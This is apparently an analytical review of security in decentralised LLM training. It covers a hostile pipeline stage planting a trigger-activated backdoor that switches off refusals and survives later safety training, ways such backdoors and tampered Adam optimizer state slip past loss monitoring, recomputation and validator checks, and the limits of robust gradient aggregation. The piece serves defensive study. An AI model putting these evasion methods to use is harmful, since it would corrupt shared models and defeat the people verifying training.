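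In real networks, the refusal behaviour that the attacker wants to switch off is spread over many layers. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, measured this spread by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They focused on the MLP weights, which process each token separately within a layer. When they copied these weights in layers 8 to 11 of a 28-layer model, it refused 13 of 100 harmful prompts, more than with any other block of four layers. When they copied them in all the layers, it refused 61. In a second pair of models, copying the same block alone produced at most 2 refusals out of 30.

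One block therefore carries only part of the refusal behaviour. But Zong and colleagues were trying to create refusals, whereas the attacker wants to stop them, which may require disrupting only one step in the process. They cite earlier research by Arditi and colleagues that supports this, in which removing a single direction from a model's activations was enough to suppress refusal. A stage in the middle of the network is well placed to do something similar, and in this attack it does so only when the trigger is present.

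### Why the task loss barely moves

The client measures the loss on finance text that doesn't contain the trigger, so the measurement never activates the backdoor. The loss can rise only if the altered weights also affect ordinary text. The attacker's training somewhat discourages this, because its examples include prompts without the trigger, paired with safe answers.

The geometry of large networks probably helps too. For a small change $\tau_s$ in a stage's weights, the loss changes by roughly $G_s \cdot \tau_s$, where $G_s$ is the stage's weight gradient on the finance data. This product is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, and they speculated that this is why the tasks interfere so little with each other. (They measured it in image models, so it may not hold to the same degree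 here.)

Their toxicity experiment also shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its average loss barely changes. After fine-tuning on toxic comments, 57% of the GPT-2 model's outputs were toxic, up from 4.8%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.6, an increase of about 0.01 in the loss.

The backdoor vector also affects how the model handles ordinary text. When Ersoy and colleagues added all of it at the start of fine-tuning, the validation loss jumped sharply, and Gensyn, the company behind the research, says a client could easily detect this. When they added it gradually, each addition disturbed the model less, and ordinary fine-tuning continued between additions. The loss stayed close to that of the clean run, and without the trigger the model gave about as many unsafe answers as a model that had not been attacked.

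### What later safety training removes

After clean fine-tuning, 20% of the model's answers were unsafe, which Gensyn describes as a side effect of the post-training. A careful client might therefore add a round of safety training at the end. Ersoy and colleagues tried this, and the model still gave unsafe answers more than 60% of the time when the trigger was present. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had inserted it all at once.

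Gensyn concludes that gradual insertion is more robust as well as stealthier, but the experiment doesn't show why. One guess is that timing made the difference. The all-at-once backdoor went in before fine-tuning began, so all 750 steps could weaken it, whereas the gradual version was complete only about a third of the way through. Another guess is that the initial jump in the loss produced large gradients, which undid part of the change.

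The safety training was also gentle. It ran for 500 steps, as many as the attacker had used to create the backdoor, but at a tenth of the learning rate. Adam largely fixes the size of each step for a given learning rate, so the safety training could move the weights only about a tenth as far. The surviving 60% may therefore reflect the strength of the safety training as much as that of the backdoor.

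Other results on persistence are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning* studied backdoors that attackers plant through training data at successive stages of post-training.

In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, largely suppressed a backdoor from earlier fine-tuning. A backdoor introduced during preference training was harder to remove. The attackers in this work poisoned data instead of editing weights, so the results don't contradict each other, but a client shouldn't assume that later training will either keep or remove a backdoor.

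### Checking a computation and checking stored weights

A verifier who repeats the hostile stage's calculations will find nothing wrong. Suppose it takes the stage's input and current weights and checks that

$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1}; \theta_s).$$

In the small example, the altered stage has weights $(2, -4)$. For a triggered input of $(1, 1)$ it sends $-2$, and a verifier with the same weights also gets $-2$, because the stage computes correctly from the wrong weights. The duplicate layers that Lu and colleagues proposed would also miss the backdoor if they copied their weights from the hostile stage.

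What would reveal the change is a check on where the weights came from. The verifier starts from an earlier state that it trusts and recomputes the update:

$$(\theta_s, m_s, v_s)_{\text{after}} = U\big((\theta_s, m_s, v_s)_{\text{before}},\; h_{s-1},\; g_s\big).$$

Here $U$ is the whole training step, including the optimizer, and $h_{s-1}$ and $g_s$ are the activations and activation gradients that the stage received. In the example, the weight $w$ and its gradient were both 0 before the update, so an honest step would leave $w$ at 0 and could not produce $-4$.

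Several recent systems check training in this way, though for a single trainer who holds the whole model. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer records a compact fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before and after every step. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, which is meant to expose edits made between steps. The system also replays randomly chosen steps and compares the results, in case the trainer disguises an edit as part of a step. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 1.19 times slower.

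*SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into segments, has the trainer commit to the state at the start of each and the weights at its end, and re-runs a random selection. Suppose a run has 30 segments and 10 of them contain an undeclared change. A verifier who re-runs 5 segments at random has about an 11% chance of missing all 10. If only one segment contains a change, the chance of missing it is 83%. Spot checks are therefore better at catching gradual insertion than a single large change. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the single large change was the one that showed up in the loss.

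*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for rounding differences between GPUs by measuring how much gradients differ between honest runs and rejecting anything beyond that range. It rejected every attack tested, including one that pushed the gradients in a chosen direction to change selected predictions, and added 14.3% computing overhead. The tests did not include a prepared weight difference like the one in the stage attack, and the paper excludes attacks on the optimizer state.

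*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes Gensyn's own system. (Ersoy is an author of both papers.) A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their weights and optimizer states to find the first step where they diverged. It then finds the first operation in that step that differs and recomputes only that operation. The referee reaches the right verdict as long as at least one provider is honest.

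Having two providers do the same work at least doubles the computation. The hashes also have to match exactly, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that forces every GPU to add numbers in the same order. With this library, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older and smaller card. The library works for one GPU at a time, and they leave pipeline parallelism to future work.

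A pipeline makes this kind of check harder because a stage's update depends on messages from other peers. The verifier needs a trustworthy record of those messages, or a hostile peer could invent inputs that would produce the weights it wants. It also needs a record of any averaging with other replicas. Neither problem looks unsolvable, but none of these four systems has solved them for a pipeline.

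### Gensyn's conclusion and Sentinel

Gensyn concludes from the attack that learning-based verification "may not provide any security", since the backdoor leaves training metrics and task performance intact. The warning seems to cover Sentinel, though Gensyn doesn't name it. Dolatabadi and colleagues, by contrast, claim that undetected tampering does little harm. They also call checkpoint-based verification ineffective against the attacks they study, citing *Verde*, and reject random spot checks because some attacks ruin a run within a few steps.

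These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attacks. A peer that sends false activations can still update its weights honestly from the messages it received, so a check on its weights would pass. A peer with a backdoor in its weights can send messages that are correct for those weights.

| Check | False message, honest weight update | Backdoor in stored weights |
|---|---|---|
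| Monitor message statistics | Detects it if the message is unusual enough | No published test |
| Recompute the output from the current weights | Detects it | Does not detect it |
| Recompute the weight update from a trusted earlier state | Does not detect it | Detects it |

Sentinel's guarantee also covers only convergence, so a backdoor can succeed completely without violating it. But Gensyn hasn't shown that Sentinel would miss the attack. Neither team tested the attack against Sentinel, and a flat validation loss doesn't prove that the activations stayed normal. Sentinel might detect the attack, since one altered replica could stand out from its honest neighbours. It might also miss it, because its running averages are meant to follow gradual changes during training, and the triggered behaviour would never appear during monitoring if no training text contained the trigger.

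Gensyn and Pluralis both build decentralised training systems and have a stake in the answer. Gensyn develops verification by recomputation, Pluralis has developed verification by monitoring, and each company's paper favours its own approach. An independent test of the backdoor against Sentinel would be better evidence than either paper's claim.

### How far the result carries

According to the abstract of Ersoy and colleagues' paper, the attack works "independent of the learned domain or dataset". The experiments don't establish this. The main text reports fine-tuning on finance data only, and the appendix adds training settings and other insertion schedules but no second dataset. The method is independent of the dataset in one sense, because the attacker prepares its vector without knowing what the client will train on. But nobody has tested whether the vector survives training on other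 kinds of data, such as medical or programming data.

The experiments also used only one model, a small one, and the hostile stage was always the second of four. In the models that Zong and colleagues studied, the block that mattered most for refusal also lay in the second quarter of the network, so a hostile stage elsewhere might have less influence. Ersoy and colleagues tried several insertion schedules and reported the best of them in detail, but they note that finding the best possible schedule would take a more rigorous analysis.

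The attack assumed that the attacker knew the base model and which layers it would hold. Gensyn considers the first assumption realistic, because the owner of a secret model would be unlikely to give its layers to strangers, and expects that an attacker could work around the second. Both points are reasonable for post-training. A run that starts from scratch, such as Pluralis-8B, has no finished base model that the attacker could use to prepare the vector. Its weights also change far more during training, so a vector prepared on an early checkpoint could be useless by the time the attacker added it.

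No later study appears to have repeated the attack or tried a defence against it. The closest work is *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which peers exchange adapters, small sets of weights that modify a shared model. Each peer prompts the adapters it receives, compares their behaviour with that of its own, and shares its findings with the others. A pipeline peer can't do this with a neighbour's stage, because a few layers can't produce a response to a prompt on their own. The operator could assemble the whole model and prompt it, but ordinary prompts would reveal little unless they happened to contain the trigger.

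The pipeline in the experiment also had no replicas. In a system like SWARM or Agora, averaging with honest copies of the stage would dilute each of the attacker's additions to the weights. Ersoy and colleagues did not measure how much of the backdoor would remain after averaging.

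## Tampered optimizer state and the copying of stage state in IOTA and Agora

Besides its weights, a stage peer stores Adam's optimizer state, which consists of two running averages for each weight. A false value there can distort training long after the peer has gone back to honest work. How far the damage spreads depends on what the replicas of a stage share. In IOTA, as Quinque and colleagues described it around its launch in 2025, replicas exchange optimizer state as well as weights, while in Agora they exchange only weights.

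### What Adam's averages do

Adam's first average, the first moment $m$, follows a weight's recent gradients and keeps a fraction $\beta_1$ of its old value at each step. The second moment $v$ follows their squares and keeps a fraction $\beta_2$. With the correction for starting at zero included, the update at step $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

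The first moment sets the direction of the step, and dividing by the square root of the second moment keeps the step's size close to $\eta$ however large the gradients are. The correction factors $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ approach 1 as $t$ grows, so they have little effect in the middle of a run.

Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 1, so that $m$ and $v$ are both 1 and each step moves it by $\eta$. If someone multiplies $v$ by a million, its square root is 1,000 and the step shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The weight has practically stopped learning. After $k$ more honest steps the stored value is

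$$v = 1 + (10^6 - 1)\,\beta_2^{\,k}.$$

The excess takes about 13,800 steps to shrink to the size of the honest part if $\beta_2$ is 0.999, the value that Altenbernd and colleagues used, and about 270 steps if it is 0.95, as in Pluralis-8B. At that point $v$ is still twice what it should be, so the steps are 71% of their normal size. Over the whole recovery, the weight loses the equivalent of about 12,400 normal steps with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999 and 240 with 0.95. Pluralis-8B took about 50 seconds per step, so 270 steps would have lasted just under four hours. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the excess would have taken eight days to shrink by the same amount.

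An edit to the first moment decays faster, but it pushes the weight in a direction that the attacker chooses. If the attacker adds 10 to $m$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the next step includes 9 of that and the one after it includes 8.1. After 44 steps, about 1% of the injection is left. In total, the injection moves the weight as far as 90 normal steps would.

A single false gradient couldn't do that, because it raises $v$ as well as $m$. When it arrives, even a huge one moves the weight by only about three normal steps if $\beta_2$ is 0.999, and by about half a step if $\beta_2$ is 0.95. An edit to $m$ doesn't change $v$, and gradient clipping doesn't limit the edit because it acts on gradients before they enter the averages.

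### Why the tampering outlasts the messages

A peer can edit $m$ or $v$ without sending a message, whereas a false activation or gradient has to go to a neighbour, who could in principle record it and have someone check it. After the edit, the peer can process every micro-batch correctly, so recomputing its activations from its current weights reveals no more than it does with a backdoor. If the edit inflated $v$, the weights also look ordinary, because they are the weights the stage had a while ago.

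Tampered optimizer state keeps affecting the weights even after the operator restores them. Suppose a weight has converged to 2, so its gradients average zero, with $v = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.001. Adding 10 to $m$ moves the weight by 0.009 at the next step and by 0.09 in total. If the operator notices after one step and resets the weight to 2 but leaves $m$ as it is, the weight drifts by another 0.081. The effect of an inflated $v$ lasts longer, because the restored weight can hardly move for thousands of steps.

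The operator therefore has to restore the optimizer state from before the edit too, or restart it. Restarting has its own trap. If the operator sets only $v$ to zero and leaves the step count high, the correction for a zero start no longer applies, and the first step is about 32 times too large with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999. (With 0.95 it is 4.5 times too large.)

A hostile peer can repeat its edit at any time, so the slow decay of the false values matters most on honest machines that have copied them. Banning the peer that made the edit doesn't remove the values from those machines.

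The pipeline attacks discussed so far falsified messages or altered weights, but none tampered with optimizer state. Estimates of the damage therefore have to be based on how Adam computes updates and on what happens when hardware faults corrupt training.

### Evidence from faulty hardware

Research on hardware faults also mostly avoids altering stored state. Xia and colleagues did not modify weights or optimizer state in their experiments, reasoning that error-correcting codes make storage failures easier to detect than errors in computation. This is reasonable for accidents. Error-correcting memory compares a stored number with check bits saved when the number was written, so it can detect a flipped bit, but it accepts anything the machine's owner deliberately writes.

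The closest large study is *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026). They simulated permanent defects in the circuit design of an H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong numbers that the defects produced, and replayed such patterns during training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million weights from scratch in 7,664 runs. In each run, one of 16 data-parallel GPUs was faulty and corrupted activations, the gradients it passed back to earlier layers, or weight gradients.

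Corrupted weight gradients did little harm. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to averaging across the GPUs, which divided the error by 16, and to the optimizer's momentum, which spread the remaining error over many steps. Both protections act before or while a gradient enters the optimizer state, so the result doesn't carry over to direct tampering with $m$ and $v$. Editing that state bypasses the averaging, and momentum then helps the attacker because it keeps applying the false value.

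Their other results suggest that a normal loss doesn't rule out damage. Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the number format, ended with a perplexity within 1% of the clean model's 28.54. But in one format, when the fault struck at every opportunity, the median run ended at 28.58 while the worst 5% ended at 192 or more. In some runs the loss curve looked normal even though the weights had been moving away from those of the clean run ever since the fault began. Two healthy runs can also end with different weights, so the difference alone doesn't prove damage. Stronger evidence of damage is that models of this kind scored lower on two language tests, the Children's Book Test and the Winograd Schema Challenge.

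According to Tyagi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yu, Gu and others injected faults into optimizer state as part of a campaign of more than 300,000 runs. Those were transient faults, which occur once at random, so they are a poor model of an attacker who chooses the value and can write it into every weight of a stage.

A fault elsewhere can also corrupt the optimizer state. If a weight's gradient is 1,000 times its normal size for one step and isn't clipped, it raises $v$ about a thousandfold at a $\beta_2$ of 0.999. Updates to that weight are then about 32 times too small, and the excess in $v$ takes some 6,900 steps to fade. A false message from a neighbour could do the same to an honest peer. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the increase in $v$ is 50 times larger but fades in about 210 steps, so a lower $\beta_2$ is safer in this respect.

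Altenbernd and colleagues limited the damage from faults by detecting suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest training step. This works if the trainer notices the fault immediately and still has the weights and averages from before the step. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, which used real faulty machines, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable training was. It also found that a well-chosen limit on each gradient entry helps. Such a limit caps what a single gradient can add to $v$, but it doesn't restrict values that someone writes to $v$ directly.

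### What the replicas share

In IOTA, peers are called miners, and a central program called the orchestrator assigns each one a layer group and signals when to merge its work with the others'. Miners of the same stage train separately, then share their complete weights and optimizer state with each other at a full synchronisation. A newcomer waits for this synchronisation and copies the state of existing miners before it starts work. Ordinary miners also run the first stage, which reads the training text, and the last, which computes the loss, so no stage's optimizer state is held only by trusted machines.

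This describes the 2025 design, and the running system may have changed since. Quinque and colleagues also planned intermediate rounds in which miners share heavily compressed weights and optimizer state, but set their number to zero in the first version.

Every Agora peer runs its own AdamW optimizer on its own gradients. In Pluralis-8B, the replicas of a stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, a different 5% each time, so they averaged each weight once every 400 steps. Pluralis now has them do this every 5 steps, so they average each weight once every 100 steps. Peers keep their optimizer state local to save bandwidth, according to Avraham and colleagues.

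| | IOTA, 2025 design | Agora, as in Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What replicas average | Weights and optimizer state | Weights only, 5% at a time |
| Who computes the average | Two miners for each piece | Pluralis' own machines |
| What an outside newcomer loads | The state of existing miners | A checkpoint saved by Pluralis' machines |
| Who runs the first and last stages | Ordinary miners | Pluralis |
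| Main check on a peer's work | A validator re-runs part of it | None after admission |

Snewin's second reason for not averaging the optimizer state in Node0, Agora's predecessor, was that the state changes slowly, so small differences between peers do little harm. This is true of differences that arise among honest peers, but the slow change also makes a deliberate alteration last, and averaging the weights doesn't repair it.

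### One tampered replica among eight

A backdoor in one replica's weights might survive averaging. Suppose one of a stage's eight replicas alters a weight by $a$. A plain average leaves that weight changed by $a/8$ in every replica, or by $a/d$ if there are $d$ replicas. To get the full change in one round, the peer has to make its alteration $d$ times as large, which makes it stand out. It could instead add $a$ again in every round, and after eight rounds the stage's weight will have moved by the full $a$ unless honest training has pushed it back.

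One of the middle stages in Pluralis-8B had 12 contributors and 4 Pluralis machines, so a contributor's share was about a sixteenth. Since each weight took part only once in 400 steps, 16 rounds would have taken 6,400 steps, or more than a tenth of the run. On the current schedule they take 1,600. (The share is only approximate, because Agora weights each peer by the number of samples it has processed since the last round. The peer counts these itself, and a false count would change its share.)

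An injected first moment behaves like an altered weight. If the replicas average only their weights, the bad replica drifts by 9 times the injected amount, in units of the normal step, and the average moves by an eighth of that drift. If they also average $m$, every replica drifts by that same eighth, and the stage ends up with the same weights.

The second moment is different, because it enters the step through a square root. Suppose one replica out of eight has multiplied its $v$ by a million. If the replicas average only weights, seven of them keep learning normally and one stands still, so the stage as a whole learns at seven-eighths of its usual speed. If they average $v$ as well, the result is

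$$\frac{7 + 10^6}{8} \approx 125{,}000,$$

and every replica now divides its steps by the square root of that, about 354. Averaging has turned one stalled machine into eight that have nearly stalled. The dilution barely shortens the recovery either, from 13,800 steps to about 11,700 at a $\beta_2$ of 0.999. With three replicas, as in Cruz's 100-billion-parameter run, the steps would be 577 times too small.

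This calculation assumes that IOTA's miners use Adam and take the arithmetic mean of $v$, neither of which Quinque and colleagues specify. They describe the average of the weights as a geometric mean, which isn't defined for two numbers of opposite sign, so they probably mean an arithmetic one. But $v$ is never negative, so it could be averaged with a geometric mean. For the eight values here, that mean is only about 5.6, which would make the steps 2.4 times too small instead of 354.

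In Agora, a tampered optimizer state can reach other replicas only through the weights it produces. This is an advantage, although it is a side effect of Pluralis saving bandwidth. The drawback is that if an honest peer's $v$ goes wrong, its neighbours don't correct it, and the peer has to wait for the error to fade.

### What a newcomer inherits

A newcomer that downloads its weights and optimizer state from one malicious peer starts with all of that peer's false values at full strength, whereas averaging would dilute them. The newcomer may then pass them on to later arrivals.

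In Node0, a newcomer downloaded its stage state from an existing peer in the same stage. If one peer in eight is bad and the newcomer picks at random, it has a one-in-eight chance of copying the bad peer. This risk accumulates as peers come and go. If each departing peer is replaced by a copy of a random survivor and the bad peer never leaves, every other machine in the stage will eventually have state copied from the bad peer, either directly or through other peers. In practice, the false averages in the optimizer state would fade over time, so this could happen only if turnover were fast or the bad peer kept renewing them.

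New contributors to Agora get their starting state from a checkpoint that Pluralis' machines save to cloud storage every 500 steps, so they don't copy it directly from one another. Avraham and colleagues introduced the checkpoint to spare those machines the work of serving downloads. Pluralis' own new machines, however, copy a running peer. The joining procedure requires only "a live same-stage peer", which in a middle stage could be a contributor. Unless Pluralis restricts the choice elsewhere in its software, a bad state could pass from a contributor to a Pluralis machine, and from there into the checkpoint that new contributors load.

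A newcomer to Agora with an out-of-date checkpoint also goes through a probation period. For 400 steps it receives averaged weights without contributing any. For another 100 it processes real micro-batches to refresh its optimizer state, still without influencing the average. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, those 100 steps reduce the old second moment to 0.6% of its original weight, which is enough for an honest checkpoint that is merely old. But a second moment inflated a millionfold would still be about 5,900 times its proper value, and the peer would begin full participation with steps 77 times too small. An injected first moment would have decayed from $m$ by then, though the weights would have moved in the meantime.

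### What each system checks

In IOTA, separate participants called validators check the miners' work. A validator picks a miner at random, copies its state at a full synchronisation, and repeats part of its training. It then compares its own activations and gradients with those the miner submitted. The miner doesn't know when a validator is checking it. Miners upload their activations to shared storage, which provides the record of messages needed for the check.

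The validator copies its starting state from the miner, so it can miss tampering that happened before the copy. If the miner had already inflated $v$, the validator takes the same tiny steps as the miner and the results agree. To catch this edit, or a backdoor in stored weights, the validator has to start from a state that it has independent reason to trust. All the replicas should hold the same state after a full synchronisation, so the validator could require the miner's copy to match the others. This would still miss an alteration that an earlier average had spread to every replica. To catch that, the validator must trace the state back to a clean checkpoint and verify the updates that each replica has contributed since.

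Starting from the right state may not be enough if the validator compares only activations. Quinque and colleagues measure agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. Over a short test, a stage that has stopped learning differs from one that is still learning by only a few small updates, so their activations may point in almost the same direction. Comparing weights and optimizer state directly would be a much more sensitive test.

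Like the spot checks in *SciCheck*, random selection is also better at catching repeated offences than single ones. If one validator watches one of 50 miners per interval, a miner that sends false messages in 50 intervals has a 64% chance of being observed at least once. A miner that edits its optimizer state once risks detection only in that interval, when it has a 2% chance of being observed, although the effect may last for thousands of steps.

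IOTA's second safeguard is in the averaging itself. It cuts a stage's weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners, and both members of a pair compute the average for their piece. If one falsifies the result, the two answers differ. This check doesn't catch tampered inputs, since two honest miners who average the same tampered upload will get the same tampered answer. A colluding group also controls any piece assigned to two of its members. With 10 colluding miners out of 50, that is 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or nearly 4%, and in those pieces the false value wouldn't be diluted at all. Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude because each knows only its own assignments, but members of a group could tell each other their assignments.

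Agora avoids this risk because only Pluralis' machines compute averages. Otherwise it relies on the software check at admission. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that after admission the operator can't confirm that a node is doing the work it was admitted to do. The check covers the program but not the numbers that the program stores in the contributor's own memory. Pluralis can remove a peer that it has caught, because each peer's credential expires unless the server renews it. Peers also shut themselves down when their logs show invalid gradients or repeated failures to average, but a dishonest owner has no reason to keep that rule.

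Altenbernd and colleagues mention an older recommendation by Elsen and others to make training deterministic and compare checksums of weights and optimizer state across replicas. This could work in IOTA just after a full synchronisation, when the copies should be identical, but not in Agora, where every replica has its own optimizer state and the weights never match exactly. Pluralis' machines receive each contributor's weights during averaging and could look for weights that lag behind or jump, but they never receive the contributors' values of $m$ and $v$. Pluralis has since introduced direct connections between peers, which make a later replay even harder because the activations don't pass through a separate machine that could keep a copy. The new central store holds signed records of each peer's registration and progress, but no activations or weights.

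### Cheating in live runs

There is little public evidence of cheating in these systems. The closest to a documented case is the collapse of IOTA's open launch, which Cruz blamed partly on unspecified attacks. Snewin discusses malicious peers in Node0 as a threat but doesn't describe an actual case.

Avraham and colleagues describe in detail who joined the training of Pluralis-8B and how often averaging failed, and they report no contributor caught tampering with its stage. The server rejected 3.3 million requests to join, with under 0.5% of these in a category that includes modified software. That category also covers outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens, and some clients sent thousands of requests each, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone tried to join with a tampered client. The lack of reported tampering is also little evidence that optimizer state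 was left intact, because Agora had no check that could have detected an edit to it.

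## What robust gradient aggregation can and cannot compare in a pipeline

Researchers have studied robust aggregation in data-parallel training for about a decade. Their methods limit the influence of false gradients by comparing what the workers send. In a pipeline, this comparison works only where replicas of the same stage average their weight gradients. Even there, a small minority of hostile peers elsewhere in the pipeline can corrupt most of the gradients that honest replicas contribute.

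### Krum, the median and centred clipping

A plain average gives no protection. As Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, point out, a single worker who knows what the others are sending can make the average come out as any vector $U$. If $n$ workers send $V_1, \dots, V_n$, the last one only has to send

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i .$$

Suppose five workers each estimate the gradient for the same weight. The four honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average to 1, and the fifth sends $-10$. The average of all five is $-1.2$, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

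Blanchard and colleagues propose a rule called Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. (Researchers call a worker that may send anything at all "Byzantine".) Krum selects one of the submitted vectors and discards the rest. If the rule has to withstand $f$ hostile workers, each vector gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ vectors closest to $V_i$. The lowest score wins. With five workers and $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The worker that sent 0.9 scores $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, the other honest workers score between 0.10 and 0.41, and the liar scores about 233, so Krum returns 0.9. If the score covered all the vectors, two liars could beat it. One would send a huge vector that drags the centre of the group far away, and the other would send a vector at the new centre.

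The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry separately across the vectors, which again gives 0.9 here. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses this rule and the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a reference point $v$, normally the result of the previous step, and limits how far each worker can pull the result away from it:

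$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is what worker $i$ sends and $\tau$ is the limit. If $v = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the liar's difference of $-10.8$ counts as $-0.5$, and the result is 0.84. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n = 0.1$, however large a number it sends.

| Rule | Result if the fifth worker sends −10 | Result if it sends 0.65 |
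|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.2 | 0.93 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Centred clipping | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Krum is less effective against the small lie than the huge one. The false 0.65 is so close to the honest 0.7 that it lowers the score of 0.7 to 0.0425, just low enough for Krum to select it. Baruch and colleagues' attack on data-parallel training exploits this kind of weakness by hiding small changes within the normal variation between honest gradients. The changes add up if the attacker repeats them at every step. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule which looks only at the current step can leave an error that persists however long training lasts. They therefore have each worker send a running average of its own gradients. Averaging cancels out most of the honest noise but not a consistent push, which makes the push easier to detect.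 In image-classification tests with 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them hostile, centred clipping with these running averages performed almost as well as training without attackers.

### What the rules assume

All these rules need several estimates of the same quantity. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, every honest worker has the same weights and draws its data at random from the same source. Their gradients then differ only by random errors that average to zero, so the true gradient lies somewhere in the middle of them.

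Honest workers must also be in the majority. If three of the five workers send $-10$, the median is $-10$, and Krum gives each of those three a score of 0, the best possible. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error of any rule can be unlimited once more than half of the workers are hostile. The proofs for particular rules often require a larger honest majority. Krum's proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ workers are hostile. It therefore covers one hostile worker in five and two in eight, but none in three, which is the number of replicas per stage in Cruz's 100-billion-parameter run. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% hostile workers, which excludes even one in eight, though Karimireddy and colleagues say that a more careful analysis could raise the limit.

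Krum's proof also holds only if the honest gradients are not too noisy. With five workers, one of them hostile, the true gradient must be more than 4.2 times as large as the typical error in an honest worker's gradient. The example narrowly fails this condition, since its typical error is about a quarter of the true value. With eight workers, two of them hostile, the factor is 6.3. Computing each gradient from more text reduces the noise.

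Robust aggregation also causes a problem with language data, even if every replica is honest, because some words are much rarer than others. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, making each digit half as common as the one before. With Krum or the median, the model learned only the two most common digits and never got past 75% accuracy. Similarly, if a rare word appears in the text of only one replica out of eight, the other seven have a gradient of zero for that word's entry in the model's vocabulary table. The median is then zero, so the model learns nothing about the word at that step, whereas a plain average would have kept an eighth of the gradient.

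### A single pipeline has one source for each value

In a pipeline without replicas, each stage receives its activation from one peer and its activation gradient from another, and only one peer computes its weight gradient. A robust aggregation rule such as the median would have only one value for each of these quantities, so it would return whatever the peer sent.

Lu and colleagues call this a "lack of comparable values". They contrast it with federated learning, a form of data-parallel training in which the data stays with its owners. In federated learning, every worker has a complete copy of the model, and a central server can collect all their gradients and look for outliers. A pipeline stage receives data only from its neighbours. Operators could run more pipelines to get more values, but they say it is difficult to balance this against the extra computing power required.

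Comparing a stage's output with other stages' outputs doesn't help, because each stage computes a different quantity. In the three-stage network, the honest activations are 1, 2 and 2. Stage 2 is supposed to send twice what it receives, so a difference between its output and stage 1's isn't suspicious.

The vectors often don't have the same shape. An example configuration from Pluralis has 13 stages. The first contains four layers and the vocabulary table, and the last contains two layers and the part that scores possible next tokens, so their weight gradients have different sizes. The eleven stages in between have four layers each. The median of their weight gradients could be computed without an error, but it would be meaningless, because the thousandth weight of one stage has no particular relation to the thousandth weight of the next.

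A stage's past output offers another comparison, which Sentinel uses, but that output comes from other texts.

### Replicas make weight gradients comparable

In a system like SWARM, the weight gradients from a stage's replicas all estimate the same quantity. This meets the requirement of robust aggregation rules, so an operator could use any of those rules in the all-reduce instead of the plain average.

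Robust aggregation across a stage's replicas would guard against an attack that Sentinel misses. A hostile peer can send correct messages to its neighbours and still submit a false weight gradient to the other replicas. Sentinel's verifiers would not detect this, because they check only the traffic between stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues deliberately leave this threat to older aggregation rules, such as the median. If one replica submits a gradient of 1,000 and seven submit 1, the median is still 1.

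A robust rule also works without identifying which peer is at fault. If a hostile neighbour sends an honest replica a gigantic activation gradient, the replica will compute a gigantic weight gradient, and Krum or the median will discard that too. Several of the most damaging attacks in the Sentinel experiments used false gradients that were far too large, so this is useful as long as only a few replicas are affected.

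Agora would need a different arrangement, because its peers average weights instead of gradients. A robust rule could compare those weights, but honest replicas drift apart, which makes a malicious peer's false weights harder to detect. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, no rule can avoid a squared error proportional to the share of malicious peers times the squared spread of the honest values.

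### Activations remain incomparable

The activations of a stage's replicas come from the same layers and have the same shape, but they represent different texts. Suppose eight replicas each process a different sentence, and each sentence's activation has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The average has ⅛ in all eight positions, and the median is zero everywhere. All the vectors are equally far apart, so Krum's tie-breaking rule selects the one from the first worker.

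The next stage would get the same vector for all eight sentences, whichever rule the operator used. If each sentence continues with a different token, the model could at best give each of the eight tokens a probability of ⅛. Its loss would then be $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ on tokens that it might otherwise have predicted perfectly.

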